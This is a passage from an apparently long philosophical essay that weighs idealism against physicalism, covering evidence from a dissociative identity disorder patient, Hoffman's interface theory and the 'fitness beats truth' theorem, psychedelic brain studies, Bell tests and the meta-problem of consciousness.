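During this period, the researchers recorded the electrical response over her visual cortex while she faced a screen showing a chessboard pattern whose black and white squares kept swapping places. They tested her in a sighted state, then a blind state, then a sighted state again, so that tiredness could not explain a weaker response in the blind state. An observer checked that her eyes stayed open and on the screen. In the sighted state the response was normal, arriving after about a tenth of a second, but in the blind state they found no reliable response.

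They concluded that her brain was suppressing visual signals at an early stage, in the thalamus or the primary visual cortex, but added that they could not completely rule out interference from factors such as cooperation and focus. People can change these responses on purpose. *Deliberate alteration of the visual evoked potential* describes a 1984 experiment in which seven of twelve people with normal vision produced abnormal responses without being detected, six of them by focusing nearer than the screen. The German patient probably did not suppress her responses by blurring her vision, since that should have affected small squares more than large ones, and the response to both disappeared. Still, the therapist was present, and the team knew which state they were testing because they called up the blind identity by name.

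The case is also rare. The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* (2026), mentions a 2001 study of 72 people with psychological blindness, all of whom had normal responses. The 2015 report Kastrup cites, *Sight and blindness in the same person*, and a 2010 report by Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues, *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder*, concern the same woman, so they are not independent evidence.

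Even if the German result is exactly what it seems, it shows only that one identity can lose an ability that another has, not that one mind can have two separate streams of experience at once. Kastrup calls it evidence of the "literally blinding power of dissociation". But if the patient's brain blocked the signals so early, probably no part of her was seeing the screen while the blind identity was present. For Ann and Ben to be alters of one mind, that mind must have Ann's experience of the cup at the same time as Ben's, with neither able to reach the other's.

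### Other evidence from patients

Kastrup offers evidence of simultaneous streams of experience. The American psychiatrist Morton Prince described a patient, "Miss Beauchamp", one of whose alters seemed to stay awake and active while another was in control. The philosopher Stephen Braude describes alters who compete for control of the body or play tricks on one another. These cases are closer to what the theory needs, but the evidence depends on interpreting what patients say and do. An alter who says she was awake in the background says so once she is in control, and her mind may have filled in the gap afterwards.

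Kastrup also cites a brain-imaging study to show that dissociation has a recognisable outward appearance. *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 female patients with 15 actresses who had practised imitating two kinds of identity. One kind managed daily life and avoided traumatic memories, and the other was caught up in them. Each woman lay in the scanner with her eyes closed, once in each identity, while the researchers measured blood flow in her brain. The patients' patterns differed between identities and also differed from the actresses' patterns.

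After exclusions for movement and other problems, the researchers analysed only 11 patients and 12 actresses. They always scanned the daily-life identity first. Scanning the actresses in the same order helps control for order effects, but the patients might have reacted differently to a second session. Thirteen of the original patients were on medication, mostly antidepressants. More recent work is on a similar scale. *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* uses data from 14 patients and 14 actresses.

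Schlumpf and colleagues see their findings as evidence against the theory that suggestion and role-playing cause dissociative identity disorder. Comparing patients with actresses who had rehearsed a few times may not be a fair test of that theory, since patients could have taken on their roles over many years. Anxiety also shows up in brain scans, and nobody infers from this that an anxious person contains a second subject. The study supports the claim that the patients' identities involve different mental states, which is much weaker than the claim that they are different minds.

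The separation between identities may also be weaker than patients believe. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, asked patients for personal details, such as a favourite food or a best friend's name, while they were in an identity that remembered past trauma. Another identity, which said it did not know these details, then had to press one button for words it had just learned and another for all other words, including the details. If this identity did not recognise the details, it should have rejected them as quickly as irrelevant words. The nine patients in the analysis took about 487 milliseconds to respond to the details and 462 to respond to irrelevant words, and the researchers concluded that information had passed between the identities.

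The finding comes from only nine patients, but earlier experiments with word lists gave similar results. Kastrup can accept it, because he already thinks that contents influence each other across a boundary. It is also possible to recognise a word without sharing the experience behind it. But the finding weakens patients' reports of separation as evidence that their experience is divided.

### A patient is not a universe

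Even better evidence about patients would not go far toward showing that a universe can divide as a person does. In *Alters of the Cosmos* (2018), on Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins asks why each of a patient's alters doesn't get its own body, if the same process gives Ann and Ben theirs. Kastrup replies in *Response to Peter Hankins* (2018). He had already suggested in *The Universe in Consciousness* that a living body is to the universal mind what a distinctive pattern of brain activity is to a patient. On this view, alters always have an outward appearance, but it takes different forms at different scales. This is consistent, but it makes the two processes analogous rather than examples of the same process.

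Hankins also wonders how sex between two alters creates a third, and what happens when an alter starves. A patient's identities don't reproduce or need to eat. Kastrup would say that biologists describe how these events look from outside. But then biology supplies the details, and the theory explains little about what the universal mind is doing when a child is conceived.

The causes differ too. Most theories of dissociative identity disorder give trauma a role, and the disorder occurs in people who already have brains, whose neural pathways can switch. Richard Carrier, in an otherwise abusive attack on Kastrup, fairly asks what could take the place of those pathways if neurons are products of thought. Kastrup can answer that neurons are what the process looks like, not what drives it, but he still has to explain why a universal mind would divide, and why it does so wherever there is metabolism.

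Chalmers says it is not at all clear how to find processes in the universe that could dissociate as a patient's do. Kastrup makes this problem harder. In 2017 he wrote that the universe has only raw experience and need not be able to know or understand anything, and he accused critics of attributing human characteristics to it. But his account of dissociation depends on associations in which one thought leads to another by a kind of logic, and he inferred these from human minds.

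### One subject, many parts or none

Dissociation can also support a more radical position, on which Ann and Ben are each identical to the universal subject. This avoids the conceivability argument, because Ann and Ben are no longer further subjects that the universal mind could exist without. But if both are the universal subject, then Ann is Ben, and she must be having every experience the universal subject has, including the view from Ben's chair. The idealist can explain why this seems obviously false by saying that Ann lacks access to the rest of those experiences when she thinks as Ann.

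Kastrup seems to hold both positions. He writes that different alters are different subjects, but also that their separation from universal consciousness is only an illusion. Chalmers reads him as saying that they are all one subject, and thinks this is the most promising approach. Ned Block interprets some experiments as showing that people experience more than they can report, which gives the approach some support. But those cases concern a few details of a scene, whereas on this approach Ann would be wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing. That is especially awkward for Kastrup, who argues for idealism from how well we know our own experience. Accepting so large an error also weakens an idealist's position against illusionists, who think introspection misleads us about what experience is like.

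Goff prefers to say that Ann and Ben are parts of the universal subject, without being identical to it or to each other. However, parts of a subject are not usually subjects. Ann's visual experience is part of her experience, but there doesn't seem to be a second person in her head who only sees. Even if there were, we could apparently conceive of Ann's whole experience without that person. Goff replies that the universe also has a non-mental nature, which we cannot yet conceive of, and that this nature explains how the universe contains smaller subjects. Nobody can show that this is impossible, but accepting it means giving up idealism.

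Itay Shani and Freya Mathews compare individual minds to whirlpools in the ocean of universal consciousness. Shani attributes each whirlpool's boundary to a concentration of experience and focus. Kastrup objects that when he concentrates on the letters he is typing, he is still aware of the edges of his visual field. This is a good objection because concentrating on one thing makes other experiences fainter without making them someone else's.

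Idealists who share the Buddhist view that there is no self can say that experiences exist but nobody has them. They then don't have to explain how a universal subject could make up Ann, because strictly speaking there is no Ann. But her toothache still goes together with her view of the cup in a way that it doesn't go with Ben's, so they have to explain how one universal bundle of experiences could make up these smaller bundles. Chalmers notes that a similar conceivability argument applies here. He thinks the problem may be easier for bundles than for subjects, but doubts that he can make sense of an experience that nobody has.

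Miri Albahari draws instead on Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy that treats a single consciousness as the only ultimate reality. She thinks universal consciousness in itself has no point of view and no division between someone who is aware and what they are aware of, so it doesn't see the cup from everywhere. This avoids part of the problem, because Ann's limited view can't conflict with a universal view if there isn't one.

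Albahari must still explain how points of view arise from something that has none. Chalmers reads her as holding that our minds emerge from universal consciousness, which produces them but is not partly made up of them. He reads Yetter-Chappell in a similar way. The conceivability argument is no objection to such views, since a cause can exist without its effect. But they share a difficulty with dualism. If physical causes are already enough to move Ann's hand, it is hard to say how a mind that is something additional could make her reach for the cup.

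## Do evolution, brain science and quantum physics favour either side?

Kastrup borrowed his comparison between perception and computer icons from Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine. Hoffman thinks evolution gives us reason to doubt that anything like a blue cup is on the desk when nobody is perceiving it. Physicalists also appeal to science, noting that drugs, injuries and electric currents that change the brain change experience too. Many popular defences of idealism rely on quantum physics, in which observation seems to play a special part.

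### Hoffman's interface theory

Vision scientists usually assume that natural selection made perception accurate, because animals that saw the world as it is tended to survive. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reject this assumption in *The interface theory of perception*. Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and they think perceptions can guide it without resembling what is there, just as a folder icon is useful without resembling the inside of a computer. *Interfacing consciousness* puts the probability that an apple we see is really there, irrespective of how we observe it, at "almost certainly zero".

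Hoffman still thinks we should take our perceptions seriously. *Objects of consciousness*, which he wrote with the mathematician Chetan Prakash, distinguishes this from taking them literally. Someone who drags the wrong folder to the bin on a computer can lose a year's work, and someone who grabs a cobra may die, even if neither the folder nor the cobra is as it appears.

### A theorem about fitness and truth

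Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, gave a mathematical argument for the theory. In their model, animals compete for resources such as food. Each animal has a limited number of percepts, or ways things can appear to it, and different foods can produce the same percept. Evolution has given the animal information about how common each food is, how often that food produces each percept, and how much it contributes to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction.

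The animal can choose by one of two rules. Under the "Truth" rule, it works out which food most probably produced each percept and picks the percept whose most probable food is worth the most. Under the "Fitness-only" rule, it works out the average payoff of all the foods that could have produced each percept, weighted by their probability, and picks the percept with the highest average.

Their example uses three foods, but the same numbers work for drinks. Suppose there are 28 cups, each holding drink A, B or C, and a person can see only whether a cup is blue or green:

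| Drink | Payoff | Number of blue cups | Number of green cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 13 | 15 |
| Average payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

A blue cup most likely holds B, worth 4, and a green cup most likely holds C, worth 3. Someone following the Truth rule therefore takes a blue cup and gets an average of (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) ÷ 13 = 5. Someone following the Fitness-only rule takes a green cup and gets an average of (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) ÷ 15 = 6.6, because the rare but valuable A usually comes in green. If these payoffs determined how many children people had, those following the Truth rule would gradually die out.

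The theorem generalises this result. Suppose an animal has n percepts, and we choose the payoffs and the probabilities of the states of the world at random. Then the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). Strict domination means that Fitness-only never does worse than Truth, whichever rule the competitor follows, and sometimes does better. The bound is zero for three percepts, a third for four, 80 per cent for eleven and 98 per cent for 101. The cups example has only two percepts, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

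Fitness-only by definition picks the percept with the highest average fitness, so Truth can match it only by picking the same one. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of this at 2/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts, and subtract it from 1 to get their bound. Their counting looks wrong, since it gives a probability of 2 when there are two percepts. But if each rule picked independently and at random from the n percepts, the two would match with probability 1/n, which would make the result stronger. The more important question is whether it makes sense to treat the picks as random.

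### Which assumptions carry the result

Someone who knows everything in the table and wants a good drink has no reason to follow the Truth rule. It makes her act as if every blue cup held B, although she knows that four in thirteen do not. The Fitness-only rule also depends on the truth, because she needs accurate figures for how many cups of each colour hold each drink. Prakash and colleagues give the followers of both rules the same percepts, so both see the colours equally well. Their theorem therefore compares two ways of using information about the world, not accurate perception with inaccurate perception.

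Hoffman's group can answer that they adopt this framework only to refute it. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), the published version of the paper, makes the theorem conditional on the assumption that perceivers infer states of the objective world, which the group rejects. But scientists who accept this assumption need not think that perceivers settle on the most probable state and ignore the others.

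The result also depends heavily on the assumption about randomness. Prakash and colleagues allow payoffs to vary arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next, whereas in nature similar things usually have similar payoffs. For example, a cup with slightly more water quenches slightly more thirst. If all the things that look alike to an animal are worth about the same to it, the most probable one is worth about as much as the average, and the two rules will usually agree.

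In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) argue that evolutionary payoffs do not reflect the structure of the world. For example, both too little and too much oxygen kill people, so the payoff rises and then falls as the amount increases. An animal that can see only two shades does better if it sees medium amounts as light and both extremes as dark than if it sees large amounts as light and small ones as dark. They then prove that the share of possible payoff functions that preserve an order, such as "less" and "more", approaches zero as the number of states and payoffs grows.

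The share does shrink quickly. There are ten billion ways to assign one of ten payoffs to each of ten amounts, and only 92,378 of them have a payoff that never falls as the amount increases. But this calculation again treats every assignment as equally likely. Oxygen's payoff rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, and most of the ten billion assignments don't have that shape.

In Hoffman's simulations, animals that track payoffs beat animals that track quantities in games designed so that payoffs don't match quantities. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, in a reply published by Leiter (2019) in *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, points out that the winning animals also perceive something accurately, namely how much a thing is worth to them. *Objects of consciousness* concedes that percepts carry genuine information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of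 objective reality. So even on Hoffman's account, perceivers detect something real, though it is partly a fact about themselves.

### Many tasks, one way of seeing

Hoffman's games usually give animals only one thing to do. In 1993 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave the example of an animal that sees a predator thirty feet away as only twenty feet away and so escapes sooner. A commenter on Leiter's blog answered that this would work badly if the animal perceived all distances this way, because food would also look closer than it was.

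*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by adding tasks to Hoffman's simulations. Each run began with 1,000 artificial agents that saw each of eleven quantities of a resource as either red or green. The agents chose among resources for 100 rounds and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring inherited their parent's way of seeing, with occasional mutations, and each run lasted 1,500 generations. A way of seeing counted as veridical, or accurate, if every quantity seen as one colour was larger than every quantity seen as the other.

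With one task, the most common way of seeing at the end was accurate in only 8 per cent of 1,000 runs, much as Hoffman would expect. The figure rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. An agent with one task can use its two colours to separate good quantities from bad ones. But quantities that are good for one task are often bad for another, so the most useful compromise is to separate large from small.

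People also do many things with a cup, such as drink from it, fit it on a shelf and hold papers down with it. But the result depends on the cup looking the same to someone who is thirsty and someone who needs a paperweight. If its appearance changed with the task, each task could have its own interface. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception. In their favour, two equal lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

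Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* proves a more general result. If perception stays fixed across tasks, selection preserves the differences that matter for the tasks an animal faces, as far as its capacity allows, and can let other differences disappear. It also discusses an objection about animals that need to keep something in balance, such as salt. An animal that perceived only how good its salt level was would know that something was wrong, but not whether it needed more or less salt. Angelucci et al.'s *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* adds that information that seems useless and takes resources to gather can still increase an animal's fitness in the long run.

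We therefore have evolutionary reasons to trust our perception of size, shape and distance, because they matter for so many tasks. We have less reason to trust it about whether the cup is blue in the way it looks, and hardly any to trust it about the cup's intrinsic nature. Physicalists can accept this, and so can many realist idealists, because natural selection would favour the same perceptions whatever the cup is made of. Hoffman's stronger conclusion would also damage some forms of idealism. Yetter-Chappell thinks the cup is blue in just the way it looks blue, which would be false if its look were only an icon.

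### Organisms as icons

Darwin's theory is about organisms, food and offspring. If Hoffman is right, these are icons too, and it is unclear why he should rely on a theory about them. *Debunking interface theory* (Bagwell 2023) argues that this makes Hoffman's argument self-defeating. Hoffman can appeal to "universal Darwinism", the idea that selection acts on anything that varies and gets copied, whether or not it is alive, but Bagwell thinks this leads to a fatal dilemma. A reply to Bagwell, *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories*, defends Hoffman's argument by arguing that the mathematics of a theory can "dethrone its fundamental concepts".

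Scientists sometimes reject a theory because of what it implies. At the end of the nineteenth century, the accepted physics implied that a hot oven should contain an infinite amount of energy. This absurd result helped lead physicists to quantum theory, and they stopped trusting the old theory about hot ovens. Hoffman could use evolutionary theory in the same way, to show that we can't believe in both natural selection and accurate perception and must give one up. But if we gave up the belief in organisms, which natural selection requires, we would lose our reason for thinking that perception is an interface.

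Universal Darwinism doesn't seem to solve this problem. To apply it to whatever lies behind the icons, Hoffman needs evidence that something there varies, copies itself and competes. But the evidence for these processes comes from fossils, genes and animals as we perceive them. This reasoning is more circular than the causal account of perception, in which scientists ended up confirming their initial belief in independent objects.

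### Conscious agents

Hoffman is also an idealist, who proposes that reality consists of "conscious agents", which perceive, decide and act on one another, and that space and time emerge from their exchanges. *Interfacing consciousness* treats this theory as separate from the interface theory, and it needs its own support. The theorem doesn't provide that support, because it treats the world only as a set of possible states, and the proof is the same whether they are states of matter, of minds or of something else. If perception reveals as little about reality as Hoffman thinks, it is no better evidence for conscious agents than for atoms.

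*What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain*, a review of non-materialist theories, reports Hoffman's claim that he can derive the equations of quantum mechanics from his description of interacting agents. But two things can obey the same equation without either being made of the other. The equation for a weight bouncing on a spring also describes the current in a simple radio circuit.

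*Fusions of Consciousness* adds that quantum field theory and gravity together show that spacetime and the objects in it are "doomed". Many physicists suspect that space and time arise from something more basic, but that wouldn't make them illusions, just as heat is real even though it arises from the motion of molecules. This work in physics also doesn't suggest that the more basic thing is conscious.

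### Changing the brain

The evidence from the brain is older and simpler. A person under a general anaesthetic normally stops seeing the cup, even if someone holds her eyes open. Damage to certain areas on the underside of the brain can leave someone with normal eyes seeing only in shades of grey. Doctors can also alter experience with a small electric current. In 2012, a team at Stanford stimulated part of a patient's brain that responds to faces, and he said that the doctor's face had changed shape.

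This is better evidence than a correlation, because doctors change the brain and the experience changes as a result. Physicalists take it to show that experience consists in brain activity. But dualists would expect the same results, so it does not settle the dispute between the two.

Kastrup thinks that a person's body is how her inner life looks from outside, so he also expects her brain and her experience to change together. He thinks an electric current applied to a patient's brain is likewise the appearance of a mental process, which disrupts the patient's own much as a thought can disrupt an emotion. This would explain how stimulating the brain can change the mind, even if the brain is only the mind's appearance.

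Anaesthesia is harder for Kastrup to explain, because the body remains while the inner life seems to stop. He replies that people who wake up know only that they can't remember anything. Someone may think she slept without dreaming and then recall a dream that afternoon. Pilots who pass out under high acceleration sometimes report memorable dreams, and there is some evidence that anaesthetised patients perceive things they later can't recall. These cases show that experience can continue when a person seems unconscious, but not that it always does.

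Kastrup gives a similar answer to the objection that brain scans show more complexity than people find in their own experience. He suggests that the extra activity corresponds to experiences they have but can't report. Both answers could be right, but if he can always appeal to forgotten or unreportable experience, it is hard to think of a scan that would count against his theory.

### Psilocybin and the quiet brain

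Kastrup thinks one kind of result counts against physicalism. In 2012, Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues published a study of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. They gave volunteers 2 milligrams of it intravenously and, for comparison, a placebo. They measured blood flow in the brains of 15 volunteers, and a signal that depends on oxygen in the blood in 15 others. Both are indirect measures of brain activity.

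The volunteers reported profound changes in experience, but the scans showed only decreases in brain activity. These were largest in regions that connect many others, including the thalamus and parts of the cingulate cortex. The more activity fell in one region at the front of the brain, the more intense the experience the volunteers reported.

Kastrup argues that if brain activity produced experience, a richer experience should need more brain activity. On his theory, a fall in activity could mean that Ann's separation from the universal mind is weakening and other experiences are reaching her.

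Physicalists need not think that the amount of experience depends on the total amount of brain activity. In a major epileptic seizure, for example, large parts of the brain become intensely active, yet the person usually loses consciousness. Some brain activity also suppresses other activity, so a decrease in one place can have large effects elsewhere. Carhart-Harris and colleagues interpreted their own result in roughly this way. The link between the size of the decrease and the intensity of the experience is also what we would expect if experience depends on the brain.

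Other studies have found increases or mixed results. Swiss researchers reported in 1997 that the brain used more glucose after an oral dose of psilocybin. In 2016, Carhart-Harris and colleagues gave the related drug LSD to 20 volunteers and found increased blood flow in the visual cortex, which correlated with stronger hallucinations. A 2017 study of 58 people found that psilocybin reduced blood flow to the brain overall but increased the share going to some frontal and temporal regions. Blood flow may be a poor guide to brain activity here, because psychedelic drugs also act on blood vessels.

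In 2024, Joshua Siegel and colleagues reported a more detailed study of seven adults, each scanned about 18 times before, during and after taking 25 milligrams of psilocybin. The drug disrupted the way activity in different brain regions normally rises and falls together. The disruption was more than three times as great as after a dose of methylphenidate, a stimulant, and people whose brains changed more reported a stronger experience. This suggests that the experience depends on how brain activity is organised, and not just on how much of it there is. Kastrup can say that this is what a weakening separation looks like. But if he would say the same about an increase, a decrease or a change of pattern, the 2012 result no longer favours his view over others.

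### Predicting and accommodating

Carrier says idealists should have to explain why brains exist at all, not only why brain activity matches experience. He argues that a good theory should lead us to expect the evidence. Statisticians measure this with likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory were true.

The following numbers are invented and show only how the reasoning works. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in physicalism and idealism, and then learns that interfering with the brain regularly changes experience. She would expect this if physicalism were true. She would not expect it just from hearing that everything consists of experience, since there might have been minds without bodies, or bodies that had no effect on anyone's thoughts. She would expect it if she also accepted Kastrup's claim that the brain is how a mind looks from outside. Say that she gives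 this version a tenth of her confidence in idealism:

| Theory | Confidence before | Probability of the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| Idealism with Kastrup's claim | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Idealism without it | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

Her new confidence in each theory is its product divided by the total, 0.504. Physicalism rises to about 89 per cent, and the two kinds of idealism together fall to about 11 per cent. Kastrup's version explains the evidence as well as physicalism does, but it was only one of many things an idealist might have believed, and idealism in general does not predict the evidence.

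The result changes if idealists have an independent reason to accept Kastrup's claim. Suppose an idealist starts by giving his version a probability of 40 per cent and other kinds of idealism 10 per cent. Idealism then ends up at about 45 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent it started with. Kastrup argues that other minds must look like something because they are part of our surroundings. This is a reason to expect minds to have some outward appearance, but it is less clear why anyone should expect an organ in which one area goes with colour and another with faces.

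Some realist idealists avoid the problem by giving the universal mind exactly the structure that physicists describe, so they can expect the same brains that physicalists expect. They took this structure from physics, but physicalists also learned the laws of nature by observation. These idealists still have to explain why those brains go with separate minds.

The comparison also leaves out dualism, which would do about as well as physicalism, and it covers only one piece of evidence. Someone might think that physicalism gives little reason to expect any experience at all, which would count against it.

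### What Bell tests rule out

People sometimes say that quantum physics has shown that things like cups aren't there until someone looks. The experiments that seem to support this most strongly test a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964. In a common version, Ann and Ben are in laboratories far apart, and each receives one particle from a pair. Ann makes one of two measurements on hers, Ben makes one of two on his, and each gets either +1 or −1.

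Suppose every particle carries settled answers in advance, and nothing Ann does affects Ben's particle, or the other way round. Call Ann's two answers a and a′, and Ben's b and b′. Then consider this sum:

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

Since b and b′ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets on the right is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The sum is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. According to quantum theory, the average can reach about 2.83. In 2015, a team in Delft measured electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and got an average of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, from 245 trials. Other laboratories have since confirmed the result with much more data.

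So the particles do not carry settled answers that only their immediate surroundings can affect, unless those answers are linked in advance to the measurements Ann and Ben will choose. Physicists often say that the experiments refute "local realism", but "realism" here means that measurements reveal answers that were already settled, not that there is a world outside the mind.

The Bell tests have not ruled out a world that exists independently of anyone's mind, because two theories that describe such a world are consistent with them. In the theory David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have definite positions, whether or not anyone looks. It fits the test results because it allows a measurement in one place to instantly affect a particle far away. The many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result happens in some branch of the universe, also fits them.

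### Consciousness and collapse

Another argument concerns quantum measurement. Physicists describe a particle by its wave function, which they use to calculate the probability of each result. Before anyone measures it, the particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as taking the left path and taking the right path. A measurement gives only one result. Textbooks describe this as the "collapse" of the wave function, but they don't define exactly what counts as a measurement.

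In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that collapse happens when a conscious being becomes aware of a measurement's result. He imagined a friend making a measurement in a closed laboratory while he waited outside. Wigner found it absurd that the friend would be in a superposition of seeing one result and seeing another until Wigner asked what had happened.

Few physicists accept this suggestion, and experiments do not show that conscious observation makes a difference. Particles in a superposition can produce a striped interference pattern. In 2004, physicists in Vienna produced such a pattern with large carbon molecules. When they heated the molecules with a laser, the molecules gave off light that could have revealed their paths, and the pattern faded, although nobody was looking at the light. Wigner could reply that the light only blurs the pattern and that collapse still requires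 a mind. His view would then be consistent with the result, but the result would not support it.

Even if Wigner was right, it would not follow that the world consists of experience. On his view, consciousness causes changes in a physical system that already exists, and a thing need not be made of what changes it. People who defend this view are usually dualists.

The idealist claim that the wave function itself consists of experience is hard to combine with Wigner's suggestion that experience causes collapse. If a universal mind experiences everything, its experience should collapse every superposition immediately, and physicists should never see interference. The idealist would have to explain why a person's experience causes collapse and the universal mind's does not.

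In *Analytic Nondualism*, Pohlmann (2024) uses interpretations of quantum mechanics to support a more limited claim, that there may be no single way the world objectively is. He then proposes that experiences need no underlying world. One of the interpretations he discusses is relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli introduced in the 1990s. On this view, a particle has definite properties only in relation to something else that interacts with it. If this is correct, no single description of the particle holds from every point of view. But Rovelli does not require the other thing to be conscious, so a cup can have a definite position in relation to a desk even in an empty room.

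## Does idealism explain consciousness or only assume it?

Even if idealists can accept everything scientists have found out about brains and particles, they may seem to have skipped the hardest part, which is explaining why seeing a blue cup feels like anything. They answer that the whole world consists of experience. Critics object that this assumes what idealists set out to explain, as if someone explained life by calling everything alive.

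An idealist doesn't have to explain how experience came from something without it, but she does have to explain why Ann sees the cup and the cup doesn't see Ann. Similarly, a biologist who decided that everything was alive would no longer have to explain how living things came from lifeless ones, but she would still have to explain why puppies grow and pebbles don't.

Idealists reply that every theory takes something as basic. Physicalists don't explain why there are any particles or fields, so idealists needn't explain why there is any experience. The hard problem is to explain how experience comes from something else, so it arises only for people who think something else is basic.

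This is a good reply, and it has a precedent in science. In the nineteenth century, many physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism as movements in a mechanical medium. They eventually gave up and treated charge and the electromagnetic field as basic. This was justified because a few equations about charges and fields explained how compasses turn and how light travels. Whether idealists may treat experience as basic likewise depends on what they can explain with it. They also face the reverse of the hard problem, because they have to explain how cups and planets arise from experience.

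Both sides have at least five things to explain:

1. Why there is any experience.
2. Why a particular brain process goes with a particular experience.
3. Why some brain activity seems to go with no experience.
4. Why people say and believe that they are conscious.
5. Why matter behaves as it does.

Idealists have the advantage on the question of why there is any experience. Physicalists can say that experience is brain activity and that identities need no explanation, but they first have to persuade people that the identity holds.

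### Brains and matter

Kastrup thinks brain activity is what a person's experience looks like from outside. This explains why the two correspond at all, but not why one pattern of activity goes with the experience of blue and another with the smell of coffee. Physicalists who identify the experience of blue with a brain state cannot explain that either. Chandaria and colleagues call this the "mapping problem", and if they are right that researchers can work on it whatever their metaphysics, neither idealism nor physicalism has an advantage here.

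Idealists have more trouble explaining brain activity that seems to occur without experience. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they liked. Activity in their brains began to build up a fraction of a second before the moment at which they said they had decided. Similarly, a driver's foot may be halfway to the brake before she is aware of any danger. Kastrup holds that mental activity cannot be unconscious, so he distinguishes having an experience from knowing that one has it. On his view, Libet's volunteers had already consciously decided, but could report the decision only once they had reflected on it.

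This is plausible for the driver, who might have seen the danger before she could tell herself so. It is less plausible for the cerebellum, which has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Damage there makes people clumsy but leaves most of their experience intact. Kastrup would have to say either that people have a great deal of experience in the cerebellum that they can never report, or that this experience belongs to someone else. Physicalists can look for some feature that the cortex has and the cerebellum lacks, though they don't agree on what it is.

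Kastrup says that idealists and physicalists have the same laws for the behaviour of matter. He compares these laws to the natural vibrations of a surface, but with universal consciousness vibrating instead. Carrier objects that physicalists would expect matter to break down into simple units of some kind, whereas nothing about a cosmic mind would lead anyone to expect quarks. Carrier overstates the contrast, because physicalism doesn't imply that there are smallest units, and physicists learned about quarks from experiments. But he is right that idealism did nothing to suggest quarks.

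### Why we say we are conscious

People have experiences, and they also say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical." Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls the problem of explaining such remarks the meta-problem. Making a remark is behaviour, so this is what he calls an easy problem, and some mechanism in the brain should explain it.

He suggests, much as illusionists do, that the brain has a simplified picture of its own states. In this picture, seeing blue is direct awareness of a simple quality, so anyone who relied on it would find it mysterious that neurons could produce such awareness. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a small program on related principles, and it produced a few statements that resemble human remarks about consciousness. Chalmers points out that most people would not think such a simple program was conscious.

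If a mechanism like this fully explains our beliefs about consciousness, Frankish's comparison with flying saucers suggests that those beliefs are no evidence that consciousness exists. Idealists can reply that the explanation still depends on consciousness. An account of a chess game may list the moves without mentioning the wooden pieces, but the pieces still moved. In the same way, an explanation of Ann's remarks may mention only the structure of what happens in her brain. An idealist thinks that everything in that structure consists of experience, so the explanation depends on experience even though it doesn't mention it.

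However, Chalmers also argues that whatever makes us conscious should play a central part in explaining why we say we are. For an idealist, a kettle also consists of experience, so consisting of experience doesn't by itself explain why Ann talks about her experience and the kettle doesn't. The difference is in how her brain is organised, as a physicalist would also say. The idealist also has to show that Ann's own experience of blue, and not just some experience of a universal mind, helps to cause her remark. This depends on solving the constitution problem.

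Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, agrees with Chalmers that explaining these intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that it will help, because each of the main positions can explain what people say about consciousness and nobody can tell which explanation is right. White is right that these remarks alone won't settle what consciousness is. But physicalists do slightly better on this question, because they and the idealists use the same mechanism to explain the remarks, and the idealists' further claim that the mechanism consists of experience adds nothing to the explanation.

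### Integrated information theory

Some scientists start from experience but still try to explain why people have as much of it as they do and why it feels the way it does. The most developed attempt is integrated information theory, which the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Tononi and Boly (2025) present the latest version, which they call "consciousness-first", in *Integrated Information Theory*.

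They begin with five features that they think every conceivable experience has. Ann's experience of the cup on the desk exists for her. It is this specific experience and not another. It is a single whole, since it could not be split so that Ann had the left half and Ben had the right. It has a border, with the desk inside it and the wall behind her head outside. And it has a structure, in which the handle belongs to the cup and the cup is on the desk.

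Tononi and Boly then turn each feature into a requirement on a physical system, using "physical" to mean only that something can affect other things and be affected by them. For example, because experience exists for itself, a conscious system must affect itself. Because experience is a whole, the system must affect itself as a whole.

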